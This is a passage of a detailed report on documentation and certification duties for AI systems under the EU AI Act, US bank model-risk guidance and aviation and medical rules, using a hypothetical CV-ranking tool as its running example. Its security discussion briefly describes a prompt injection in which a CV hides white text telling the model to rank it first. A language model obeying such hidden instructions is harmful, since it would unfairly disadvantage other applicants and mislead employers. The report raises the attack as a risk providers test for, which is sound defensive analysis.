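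In November 2025 EASA turned this work into its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and opened a consultation that ran until February 2026. Committees at the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a matching standard, ARP6983 or ED-324, for developing machine learning components. It was still a draft when EASA made its proposal. Without settled rules, a manufacturer has to agree with the regulator on what evidence is sufficient for each project. This is slow, and a developer can't tell in advance how much documentation it will need.

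### Banking and the importance of a model

Banks have used statistical models for decades to predict losses and decide who gets a loan, so their regulators never relied on tracing an output to a written rule. On 17 April 2026 the three main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, ties the effort a bank puts into a model to the model's materiality, which depends on exposure and purpose.

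Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can measure by, for example, the size of the loan portfolio the model covers. Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for, and models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally count as riskier. Either factor can make a model material, so a model covering a small portfolio could still need close attention if a regulator relies on its results.

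If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only have to list the model and watch for signs that it is becoming material. More material models need more rigorous testing and validation. Validators check that the design and assumptions make sense, compare predictions with actual outcomes, and monitor the model in use. They need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. The agencies also recognise that comparing a model with others, or using tools to interpret it, may be more practical than reading its theory. Most of this guidance suits machine learning better than DO-178C does.

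The agencies explicitly link the rigour of testing and validation to materiality, but they give documentation only two sentences. They write that adequate documentation supports risk management and helps a bank keep operating and track recommendations. They don't list documents or say what a more material model needs. The 2011 guidance set a more demanding standard, which was enough detail for somebody unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its limitations and its key assumptions. Banks can no longer look up how much to write, and examiners have less to hold them to.

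A bank won't face supervisory criticism for not following the guidance, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin in which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced it. The agencies can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank that relies on many complex models may need it too.

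The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because, according to a footnote, these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The same footnote keeps other AI models in scope, so the guidance covers a neural network that scores loan applications but not a generative chatbot that advises the loan officer. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still expect a bank to decide what controls the chatbot needs through its general risk management.

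The American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the controls for agents themselves. The agencies could reply that detailed rules for such new technology would soon be wrong, and in April they planned to ask banks for information about their use of AI. But a large bank could now have thorough validation records for an ordinary scoring model and much thinner ones for an agent that contacts customers, even if the agent could do more damage.

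### What transfers to AI

The medical rules offer the most useful practices for an AI regulator. A developer could treat its system as high-risk until it has justified a lower rating, as under IEC 62304, so that it would no longer benefit from leaving the risk unassessed. It could also keep detailed records at every risk level but submit them only at the higher levels, as the FDA's scheme allows.

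The banking agencies want banks to assess risk across all their models, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions and so fail together. The same risk arises when many companies build products on one general-purpose AI model. A fault in that model could affect all the products at once, even if each deserved a low rating by itself, and none of the rating schemes for single products would show this.

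Banking's measure of importance transfers less well. The agencies define model risk in terms of financial consequences, and exposure in terms of the bank's own decisions. An employer using the same measure would rate the hiring software as unimportant if it filled only a few junior posts, however badly it treated applicants over 50.

Other parts of these schemes depend on conditions that AI often doesn't meet. Engineers can say in advance what it means for a pump or a flight instrument to fail, and they usually notice when it happens. But a recruiter can't tell whether hiring software wrongly rejected someone without rereading the application. The difficulty is greater for generative AI. Developers are supposed to derive their pass marks from design requirements, but Lenz points out that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't explain how to write those requirements.

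People in these fields also learn from records of what goes wrong. Accident investigators publish detailed findings on air crashes, device makers have to report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA, and banks find out which borrowers repaid. These records have gaps, since a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, but they are far better than the records for most uses of AI.

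Assessors in the older fields have also seen many similar products, and they start from principles that engineers understand well. They can still misjudge a new product, as they did the flight control software of the Boeing 737 MAX. An experienced assessor of AI may know what good documentation looks like but be unable to predict from it how the system will behave. Bodkin and colleagues draw this contrast between AI and established schemes that certify people's knowledge, such as those for nuclear operators.

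## What must be documented under the EU AI Act at each level of risk?

The EU AI Act determines a system's risk level mainly by its intended use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk.

| Level | Examples | What the provider has to document |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, reading employees' emotions at work | No documentation makes these uses lawful |
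| High-risk | Sorting CVs, scoring exams, AI in robot-assisted surgery | A full technical file, along with logs, instructions and quality management records |
| Disclosure duties only | Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | No technical file, but the provider has to mark the output as artificial |
| Minimal risk | Sorting holiday photographs | Nothing |

The same technology can fall into different risk classes depending on where it is used. Software that reads emotions from faces, like the software in the RIOT art installation, is high-risk in a gallery but prohibited in most cases in an office.

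Records can still help a company stay clear of a prohibition. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A provider would find this hard to show without records of testing its filters.

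The disclosure duties have generally applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe, and they require far less paperwork than the high-risk rules. For technical documentation, the four risk levels work much like a single threshold, because a high-risk system needs a file with nine items and a system just below that level needs none. However, a provider that exempts its own system from a listed high-risk use must record why.

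### Two routes into the high-risk class

One way for an AI system to be high-risk is to be a safety component of a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or to be such a product itself. In either case, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. Lifts are covered, for example, and software that stops a lift's doors from closing on somebody is a safety component. Under the 2026 amendments, AI used only for convenience or efficiency, such as software that predicts which floor the lift should wait at, doesn't count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

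For products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices, the Act applies alongside the product law, and the manufacturer puts the documentation for both in a single file. For products in Section B, such as aircraft and cars, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and the requirements for AI are supposed to come from the product's own law. The 2026 amendments moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The maker of a factory robot will therefore find its documentation duties in machinery law, and the European Commission has to add requirements to that law that match the Act's.

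A system can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses fall into eight areas, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, including education, employment and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated tool for matching and ranking job applicants as an example of a high-risk use. Such a tool can be high-risk even if nothing has gone wrong or is likely to.

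### The nine items of Annex IV

The provider must write the file before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the file is meant to demonstrate that the system meets the Act's requirements and to let authorities and notified bodies assess whether it does. The Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the minimum contents.

| Item | What it asks for | What an assessor can check with it |
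|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Purpose, provider, version, hardware, connections to other software, user interface, instructions | Whether the file covers the right system, and whether deployers get usable instructions (Article 13) |
| 2. Development | Methods, bought-in parts, design choices, architecture, data, human oversight, planned changes, tests, security | Quality of the data (Article 10), oversight (Article 14), accuracy, robustness and security (Article 15) |
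| 3. Performance and control | Capabilities and limits, accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable harms, oversight, input data | Whether the system is accurate enough for its purpose, and whether people can control it (Articles 14 and 15) |
| 4. Choice of metrics | Why the performance measures suit this system | Whether the accuracy figures mean much (Article 15) |
| 5. Risk management | A detailed description of the risk management system | Whether the provider finds and reduces risks throughout the system's life (Article 9) |
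| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | Whether the file and the earlier assessment still describe the system (Article 11) |
| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or a detailed account of other solutions | How the provider claims to meet each requirement for high-risk systems |
| 8. Declaration | A copy of the EU declaration of conformity | Whether the provider has formally taken responsibility for this system (Article 47) |
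| 9. Monitoring | How the provider will evaluate the system in use, including its monitoring plan | Whether the provider would notice if performance got worse (Article 72) |

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has published a long guide to these items, based on a pilot project with companies. The guide isn't binding. It predates the 2026 amendments, but those didn't change Annex IV.

### A ranking tool, item by item

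Suppose the hiring company replaces version 3.1 with version 4.0, which ranks applicants instead of rejecting them. The company licenses a language model from a larger AI developer, trains it further on past hiring decisions, and sells the result to employers as an online service. Recruiters first see the 20 highest-ranked applicants for each job.

For item 1, the company writes that version 4.0 ranks applicants for office jobs so that a recruiter can decide whom to interview. An assessor can then check whether the rest of the file fits this purpose. For instance, tests on applications for warehouse jobs would be weak evidence that the system works for office jobs. The company also explains how the service connects to employers' databases and which version of the language model it uses. Annex IV requires the provider's name, and AESIA goes further than the law by taking this to include the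 roles and qualifications of the people who built the system. Those details could help an assessor, but leaving them out shouldn't make a file incomplete.

Item 2 takes the most work. The company has to say what the system is designed to optimise, which here is agreement with recruiters' past choices. An assessor should be wary of this, because a tool that imitates past recruiters can also reproduce their prejudices. The company also has to describe where the past decisions came from, how it cleaned and labelled them, and any trade-offs it made in meeting the Act's requirements. AESIA gives the example of benefits software whose provider accepted more wrongful approvals to make refusing an eligible family less likely. The hiring company might similarly explain why it shows recruiters 20 applicants and not 10.

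The security part of item 2 should cover attacks specific to language models. For example, an applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV telling the model to rank that CV first. The company needs to record whether it tested this attack and what happened.

Item 2 also requires test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. Suppose the company tests version 4.0 on 100 past vacancies, each with 50 applicants, 10 of whom recruiters judged to be qualified. The tool ranks 880 of the 1,000 qualified applicants (88%) in the top 20 for their vacancy.

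Item 3 requires the company to report the tool's accuracy for the particular groups on whom employers will use it. Of the 1,000 qualified applicants, 200 were over 50, and the tool put 160 of them (80%) in a top 20, compared with 720 of the other 800 (90%). Item 2 of Annex IV also requires the company to document the measures it used to detect potentially discriminatory impacts, so if it never recorded ages, its documentation would be clearly incomplete. But Annex IV doesn't specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable, so the assessor would have to decide.

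Bias by ethnicity or health is harder to test for, because EU law specially protects data about them. A new Article 4a, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows providers to use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and no other data, including synthetic data, would do. The provider must record why it needed the data, and delete the data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion is sensible for privacy, but an auditor who arrives three years later may be able to read the results by ethnicity but not recalculate them.

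Item 4 is needed because some performance figures are misleading. Across all 5,000 applicants, version 4.0's top 20s agree with the recruiters' judgements about 75% of the time, but a tool that recommended nobody would score 80%, because 4,000 of the applicants were unqualified. The share of qualified people who reach the top 20 is a better measure, since recruiters may never look further down the list. The company would have to explain this choice, and an assessor could object that the measure doesn't show how many unqualified people also reach the top 20.

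For item 5, the company describes how it finds and handles risks, such as the tool marking down parents for gaps in their careers. *High-risk AI systems*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that this has to be a continuous process, with regular reviews throughout the system's life. A list of risks last updated the month before release would suggest that the company isn't doing these reviews.

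Item 6 covers changes the company has made, while part of item 2 covers changes it has planned. AESIA asks for the same information about both, and its example of a planned change is an update that two customers requested after release. But the distinction matters legally, because a change can count as a "substantial modification" only if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, according to the definition quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The hiring company expects its supplier to release a new language model every few months. It could write in advance that it will adopt each new model only if the tool still puts at least 88% of qualified applicants in the top 20 and the gap between age groups doesn't grow. The FDA accepts similar change plans for medical devices.

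The company will have little to list under item 7 at present. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard had come out by then and that the others were still in development. The published standard covers quality management, which is a duty of the company, while item 7 is mainly about requirements for the system itself. The hiring company would therefore have to describe its own solutions for data, oversight, accuracy and the other requirements, and an assessor would have to judge each one without a standard to compare it with.

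Item 8 is a short document in which the company declares, under its sole responsibility, that version 4.0 complies with the Act. As a first-party statement, it adds no evidence about the tool, but it identifies the system and the person who signed the declaration.

The monitoring plan for item 9 could require the company to collect interview results from employers every quarter and compare them by age group. It should also cover what the company will do if employers don't send the results. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template. Lawmakers dropped an earlier provision for a compulsory template, partly so that providers could design plans that suit their own organisations.

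### What the supplier has to hand over

The hiring company can measure how well version 4.0 ranks people, but it can't learn from testing where the language model's original training data came from, how the supplier selected it, how much computing power training took, or whether the supplier will change the model next month. The company needs its supplier's records for these parts of items 2 and 6.

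AESIA advises providers that use a pre-trained model to record why they chose it, which version they used, how they modified it, and what they did about its drawbacks. It also advises them to cite the supplier's documentation and note whether the supplier developed the model with high-risk uses in mind. However, the citation is of little use if it leads to a model card with no section on limitations.

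Article 25 is meant to help with this. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, requires the company and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply fully with the Act. It explicitly covers suppliers of AI models. But it doesn't list any documents, so what the supplier provides depends on negotiation, and a small software company has little bargaining power against a large AI developer. The EU's AI Office may draft voluntary template contract terms.

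The Act is more specific about a situation that looks similar. Suppose an employer buys a general office assistant, which nobody sold as a hiring tool, and sets it up to rank applicants. By changing the assistant's purpose, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to produce the whole Annex IV file. The company that first sold the assistant then has to supply, where relevant:

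- enough technical documentation to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and ways the system fails
- targeted technical access, including for testing.

The seller avoids these duties if it clearly specifies that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system, and cautious sellers will presumably do so in their terms. An employer that ignored this restriction would have to write the file without any right to the seller's documents under this provision. Even when the duties apply, they don't override trade secret protection.

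Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt from the written agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the hiring company had downloaded an open language model from Hugging Face, it would seem to need an agreement with the model's developer. The developer may not reply, and the law doesn't specify how to get an agreement.

The 2026 amendments did add a penalty for breaching either of these duties, under the same provision that covers most other breaches. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. This should make large suppliers more willing to answer questions, although they could meet the literal terms of the agreement with fairly thin documents.

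### Logs, instructions and how long to keep them

Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release, and oversee its operation. Annex IV has no heading for these logs, but AESIA suggests using item 9 to describe how they are stored.

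Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits must log at least when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for hiring software, so the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Version 4.0's log should show which language model the tool used and what the recruiter did next, as well as the basic details of each ranking.

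*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and AI, such as confusion about who is responsible for a decision, and that ordinary system logs miss them. For example, a log could show when a recruiter approved all 20 names, but not whether the recruiter had read any of the applications.

The instructions for use are for the deployer, in this case the employer. AESIA expects them to explain how to interpret a result, how accurate the system is, which misuses the provider foresees, and how a person can override the system. For version 4.0, they should state that the tool misses one in five qualified applicants over 50, so that employers can tell recruiters to look further down the list. The instructions are also part of item 1, so an assessor can check whether the company told customers about the problems it found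 in its tests.

The quality management system covers the provider's procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products. The provider may adapt it to the size of its organisation, but it must still be rigorous enough to make the AI system comply. An assessor can use its records to check whether the test of version 4.0 followed an established procedure.

Providers have to keep the technical file, the quality management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by notified bodies available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Each EU country has to decide how these documents stay available if a provider goes bankrupt. In AESIA's guide, an imaginary start-up prepares for this by leaving the access details for its backups with a notary.

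Logs can be deleted much sooner. The software vendor Flux Point Studios notes that providers and deployers must keep them for at least six months. Other laws may require longer, and deployers must also keep their logs for a period that suits the system's purpose. If an employer kept its logs for only the minimum period and an applicant rejected in January complained in September, the company could still have documentation of how version 4.0 works in general but no record of how it ranked that application.

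### One list for the whole high-risk class

Within the high-risk class, the nine headings in Annex IV are the same for an artwork that reads faces, a tool that ranks job applicants and software for a medical device. Phrases such as "where relevant" allow some variation, but this mostly depends on how a system works rather than how dangerous it is. For example, a system that learned nothing from data has no training set to describe.

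The extra care that a more dangerous system deserves has to come from more detailed entries and from the reviewer. Some systems need an independent assessment, while others, including most of those in Annex III, go through internal control. Smaller firms may use a simplified form.

The Act gives little guidance on how detailed the documentation must be. Under item 3, the hiring company might compare two age groups using 1,000 qualified applicants, while a rival might test 50 people and write a single paragraph. Both files would have something under every heading. An assessor could still reject the rival's file, because Article 11 requires information that is "clear and comprehensive" enough to assess compliance. But because most of the standards are missing, the assessor would have to argue case by case that a file falls short.

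### Why the duties now start in 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so as of December 2026 the Act does not yet require any provider to have an Annex IV file.

The regulation may also reduce the duties for some Annex I products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements can be limited because product law already protects people at least as well. These may include the technical file. Makers of medical devices, for example, already keep a risk management file, so a second version would be redundant. The Commission will have to be careful with bias, though, because a device can be safe for patients on average and still miss disease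 more often in one group.

Lawmakers agreed to the delay mainly because the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and the arrangements for assessment, according to the Official Journal of the European Union. Europe's standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Lawmakers expected compliance to cost much more without standards, and feared that countries would interpret the rules differently. A company that based its documentation on its own reading of the Act might have to redo much of it later.

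This is a good reason to delay the requirements that depend on agreed methods, such as how to test a system's robustness, but a weaker reason to delay basic record-keeping. Item 7 already provides for a company that has no harmonised standard to follow, and AESIA explained every item in 2025 without one. The hiring company doesn't need a standard to write down where its training data came from or to keep its test results, and these records are the hardest to recover later. The new dates are fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies will face the same problem in December 2027.

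The delay also lets more systems avoid the rules. The rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. If the hiring company starts selling version 4.0 in November 2027, it can keep selling it to new employers for years without an Annex IV file, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. This gives the company a reason to put off improvements, including one that would help applicants over 50. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, because their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

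## Who checks the file, and what does a certificate vouch for?

Under the EU AI Act, the company that wrote the technical file is often the only one that has to check it before the system goes on sale. The Act requires assessment by an outside organization, called a notified body, for only some high-risk systems. Many people believe that all high-risk systems need it, and some official pages encourage this belief. For example, *Notification*, a web page by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, states that a notified body must assess any high-risk AI system.

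The route depends mainly on why a system is high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), by staff of Germany's accreditation body, describes the routes in detail. Three systems from earlier examples would follow different routes.

| System | Why it is high-risk | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4.0 of the hiring software | Its use, employment, is in Annex III | The provider alone |
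| An artwork that reads emotions from faces | Its use, biometrics, is in Annex III | A notified body, unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards |
| A program that screens retinas for disease | It is a medical device that needs outside assessment | A notified body, under medical device law |

Until the standards are ready, the artwork therefore faces a stricter check than the hiring software, although the hiring software can cost people jobs.

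### Internal control

Annex VI of the Act describes internal control, in which the provider makes three checks:

- Its quality management system meets the requirements in Article 17.
- The information in the technical file shows that the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
- The way the company really developed the system, and its plans for monitoring it, match the file.

The provider then signs the EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and, for most Annex III uses, registers the system in an EU database.

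In the second check of version 4.0, the company that wants to sell the tool decides, among other things, whether it is accurate enough when it puts 90% of younger qualified applicants in the top 20 but only 80% of those over 50. Annex VI doesn't require the company to use staff who had no part in building the tool, whereas aviation's DO-178C requires separate checkers for many of its objectives. Annex VI also doesn't require the company to rerun any tests. A colleague who only read the file wouldn't notice if somebody had dropped inconvenient applications from the test data.

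The hiring company can't choose the notified body route instead, because the Act requires internal control for every Annex III area except biometrics. A seller who advertises hiring software as "certified under the AI Act" is therefore claiming a certificate that doesn't exist. A buyer can also check the CE marking for a notified body's identification number, which follows the letters if one took part in the assessment. Version 4.0 would have no number.

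The Act's preamble justifies this arrangement on the grounds that existing certifiers know product safety, while these uses involve different kinds of risk. It describes the limit on outside assessment as suitable for an initial phase, and the European Commission can later extend the notified body route to the other areas. Authorities can also demand the file after the system is on sale, which gives the provider some reason to be careful but doesn't help applicants whom the tool ranks badly in the meantime.

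### What a notified body does under Annex VII

A provider that needs an outside assessment applies to a notified body of its choice. It hands over the technical file and its quality management documents, and declares that it hasn't made the same application to another notified body.

The notified body first assesses the quality management system against Article 17. It then examines the technical file and may ask for further evidence or tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out suitable tests itself. Suppose the makers of the RIOT artwork applied for a certificate for their improved model, which recognised the right emotion for 68% of people overall but only 46% of those aged 70 and over. The notified body could ask for a larger test on older faces, or run one itself.

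The notified body can also get full access to the training, validation and test data, where this is relevant and necessary for its work. It can get access to the trained model and its parameters only if it gives reasons and has first exhausted every other reasonable way of verifying compliance. This protects trade secrets, and often the data and ordinary testing will be enough. But the notified body must explain why it needs access to the model, which is hard to do for a problem it hasn't yet discovered.

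If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate that identifies the system and states the conclusions of the examination and any conditions. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically to check that it still follows its quality management system, and may retest the certified systems. Annex VII doesn't require unannounced audits. This carries a risk already seen with medical devices, where the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unauthorised industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was certifying its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally oblige notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business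 records, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU medical device law now requires unannounced audits. An Annex VII certificate shows that a system complied on the evidence the notified body obtained, and a dishonest provider still has some control over that evidence.

### Products with their own law

For products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and that assessment also covers the AI requirements. The maker of the retinal program can therefore have the device and its AI assessed together. The text as amended in 2026, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also applies parts of Annex VII, including the assessment of the quality management system, the powers to obtain data and order tests, and the periodic audits.

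Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it has followed harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Most of those standards don't exist yet. Under the same paragraph, a manufacturer needn't choose an outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI. It isn't obvious how the two rules fit together while the standards are missing, so a manufacturer would be wise to ask its regulator.

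Jacobs and colleagues doubt that all these borrowed procedures suit AI. Most come from a set of eight modules, lettered A to H, that EU lawmakers reuse across product laws. Several modules concern whether each manufactured item matches an approved design. This matters for lifts, because any one of them could have a bad weld. Copies of a program are identical, so checking each copy would reveal little, but a single update can change all of them at once.

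### How many notified bodies are there?

Very few organisations seem to have been ready for this work by early December 2026, and possibly no country had designated any. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designation procedures to begin only after the EU and its member countries had passed further rules, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices before the rules for regulated products apply in August 2028. Team-NB's members would benefit from an easier timetable, but they also know how long designation takes.

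*Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI*, an announcement by the German testing company DEKRA, describes DEKRA as the first laboratory accredited under the AI Act, for biometric systems. The Dutch Accreditation Council granted the accreditation, which is evidence that DEKRA is competent. Accreditation alone does not allow an organisation to act as a notified body. A national authority must also designate it and notify the Commission and the other EU countries.

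The 2026 amendments are meant to speed this up. An organisation that wants to assess both a type of product and the AI in it can submit one application and undergo one assessment, if the product law allows it. An organisation that already covers several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act. Existing notified bodies for Section A products must apply by 28 January 2028. They can assess AI before then if the authority that approved them has checked their independence and their competence in AI. Some assessments can therefore go ahead even if few new designations are made, but there could still be long queues.

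The amendments also put the European Commission's AI Office in charge of outside assessments for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, with several exceptions, and for systems that belong to a very large online platform or search engine. The change will mainly affect biometric systems, because the exceptions include regulated products built on such models, and biometrics is the only Annex III area with outside assessments. The provider applies to the Commission, which must give the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The Commission can immediately take the work away from a notified body that does it badly.

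### The first harmonised standard

Providers now have a standard to follow for the first of the three checks under internal control. EN 18286 sets out requirements for a quality management system under the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks regulation, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

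The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a good idea of the records involved, though the final text may differ. The right-hand column lists what the hiring company might keep.

| Heading in the draft | Possible record for version 4.0 |
|---|---|
| Strategy for regulatory compliance | Which parts of the Act apply, and how the company will meet them |
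| Data management | Where the past hiring decisions came from, and who may change them |
| Verification and validation | The test plan, the results by age group and who approved them |
| Supply chain | What the language model's supplier has agreed to provide |
| Changes to AI systems | Each new language model, why the company adopted it and what it tested first |
| Post-market monitoring | Interview results that employers send back |
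| Nonconformities | A test that failed to record ages, and what the company did about it |

The draft also has an annex on consulting people about effects on their fundamental rights. For hiring software, the people consulted could include older applicants or groups that represent them.

Following the standard gives a company a presumption of conformity. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explains that the law automatically treats manufacturers who rely on a cited harmonised standard as complying with the matching legislation. EN 18286 matches Article 17, so the hiring company's quality management system would be presumed to comply with that article. The company doesn't need a certificate for this, because the presumption comes from following the standard.

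EN 18286 covers only one duty, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates when it says the standard "changes everything". For instance, the standard doesn't allow makers of biometric systems to switch to internal control, because that option depends on standards for the AI system itself.

Those standards, which were still in development in October, include ones for risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Under the 2026 amendments, a system also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products.

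The draft on risk management shows how much the missing standards may leave providers to decide. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which went out for comment in May, treats risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The hiring company would still have to decide whether a gap of ten percentage points between age groups is acceptable, but it would have to write down its criterion. An assessor could then object that the criterion was too lax, or that the company chose it after seeing the results.

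### Who writes the standards?

The presumption of conformity gives a lot of influence to the people who write harmonised standards. If they decide that a small test is enough evidence of accuracy, a provider can rely on that decision, and an authority that disagrees has a harder case to make.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. It wanted the Commission to disclose who employed the experts, require consultants to name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. Two months before complaining, it had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and some of the minutes. The Commission replied in August 2025, after the complaint, that it held no documents showing who the experts worked for and did not directly receive the minutes.

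In its answer to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argued that its own controls were sufficient. Seven of its officials had registered as observers on the committee, where they explained the law but didn't draft the standards. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission can refuse to cite a finished standard that doesn't meet the Act's requirements, but says it otherwise has no power to interfere in the technical content.

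In a decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, the Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve more civil society groups, but encouraged it to press the standards organisations to be more open, and made several suggestions. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced the request two days later.

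Companies that build AI know a great deal about testing it, so a committee without them would probably write worse standards. Publishing their names would still allow them to take part, and would let readers see whether, for example, the experts who argued for a lighter test worked for a company that would have to pass it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

A company that can't get a certificate under the Act can still pay for voluntary certification. The best-known standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures that govern how it develops or uses AI.

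The company must assess its AI risks, including possible effects on individuals and society, and decide how to treat them. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and justifies what it has included and left out. The standard provides 38 controls to check this list against, covering subjects such as data, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. A company that only uses AI bought from others could reasonably exclude some controls on development. If the hiring company excluded the control on where its data came from, an auditor should expect a strong justification.

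The company must also keep records of other things, including:

- the scope of the management system and the AI policy
- the results of risk assessments and of assessments of impact on people
- evidence that staff are competent
- internal audits and management reviews
- failures to meet the requirements, and what the company did about them.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 is the general standard for organisations that certify management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for AI, covering what auditors need to know and how certifiers plan audit time. Under the general standard, the first audit has two stages. Auditors first review mainly the documents and the company's readiness, then examine whether the company follows its procedures. They return at least once a year, and the company needs a full new audit after three years. These standards don't stop an unaccredited firm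 from selling certificates, so a buyer should check who accredited the certifier.

A buyer learns little about the hiring software from such a certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate and no limit on the gap between age groups. The company could record that managers accepted the gap, plan to review it next year, and still pass the audit. The certificate's scope might also cover the team that builds an interview scheduler but exclude the team that builds version 4.0. A careful buyer would ask for the scope, the statement of applicability and the test results.

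The certificate also doesn't show that the software is lawful, because the Commission hasn't cited ISO/IEC 42001 as a harmonised standard under the AI Act. An annex to the draft of EN 18286 matches the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certified company should still be able to reuse many of its procedures. But the draft defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers, while ISO/IEC 42001 gives an organisation much more freedom to set its own objectives.

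### Certifying a particular system

Other schemes certify a particular system, and Brogle and colleagues piloted one in finance in 2025. The assessor can examine what the system is for and how well it works, and the requirements can be specific to its use. For example, a tool that summarises company reports for investors needs tests for invented figures, and hiring software needs tests across age groups.

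| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary system certificate | Annex VII certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A management system within a stated scope | A named system and use | A named system; the notified body assesses the quality system too |
| Who sets the requirements | The standard, and partly the company | The owner of the scheme | EU law |
| Effect of a bad test result | The company may pass if it handles the result properly | The system can fail | The system can fail |
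| Role under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Usually none | Required for some systems |

A system certificate gives a buyer of version 4.0 more relevant evidence, but its value is limited by the scheme's requirements. The makers of the RIOT artwork assessed a particular system in detail and passed it despite its poor result for older people. Detailed requirements also take more work to write, because each new use needs its own. One set of management requirements can serve both a bank and a hospital, which helps explain why management certificates are easier to sell widely.

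### What happens when the model changes?

An Annex VII certificate can last up to four years for an Annex III system, and a certificate for a regulated product can last up to five. Few AI systems will stay the same for that long. If the hiring company's supplier releases a new language model every three months, version 4.0 could use 16 different models over four years.

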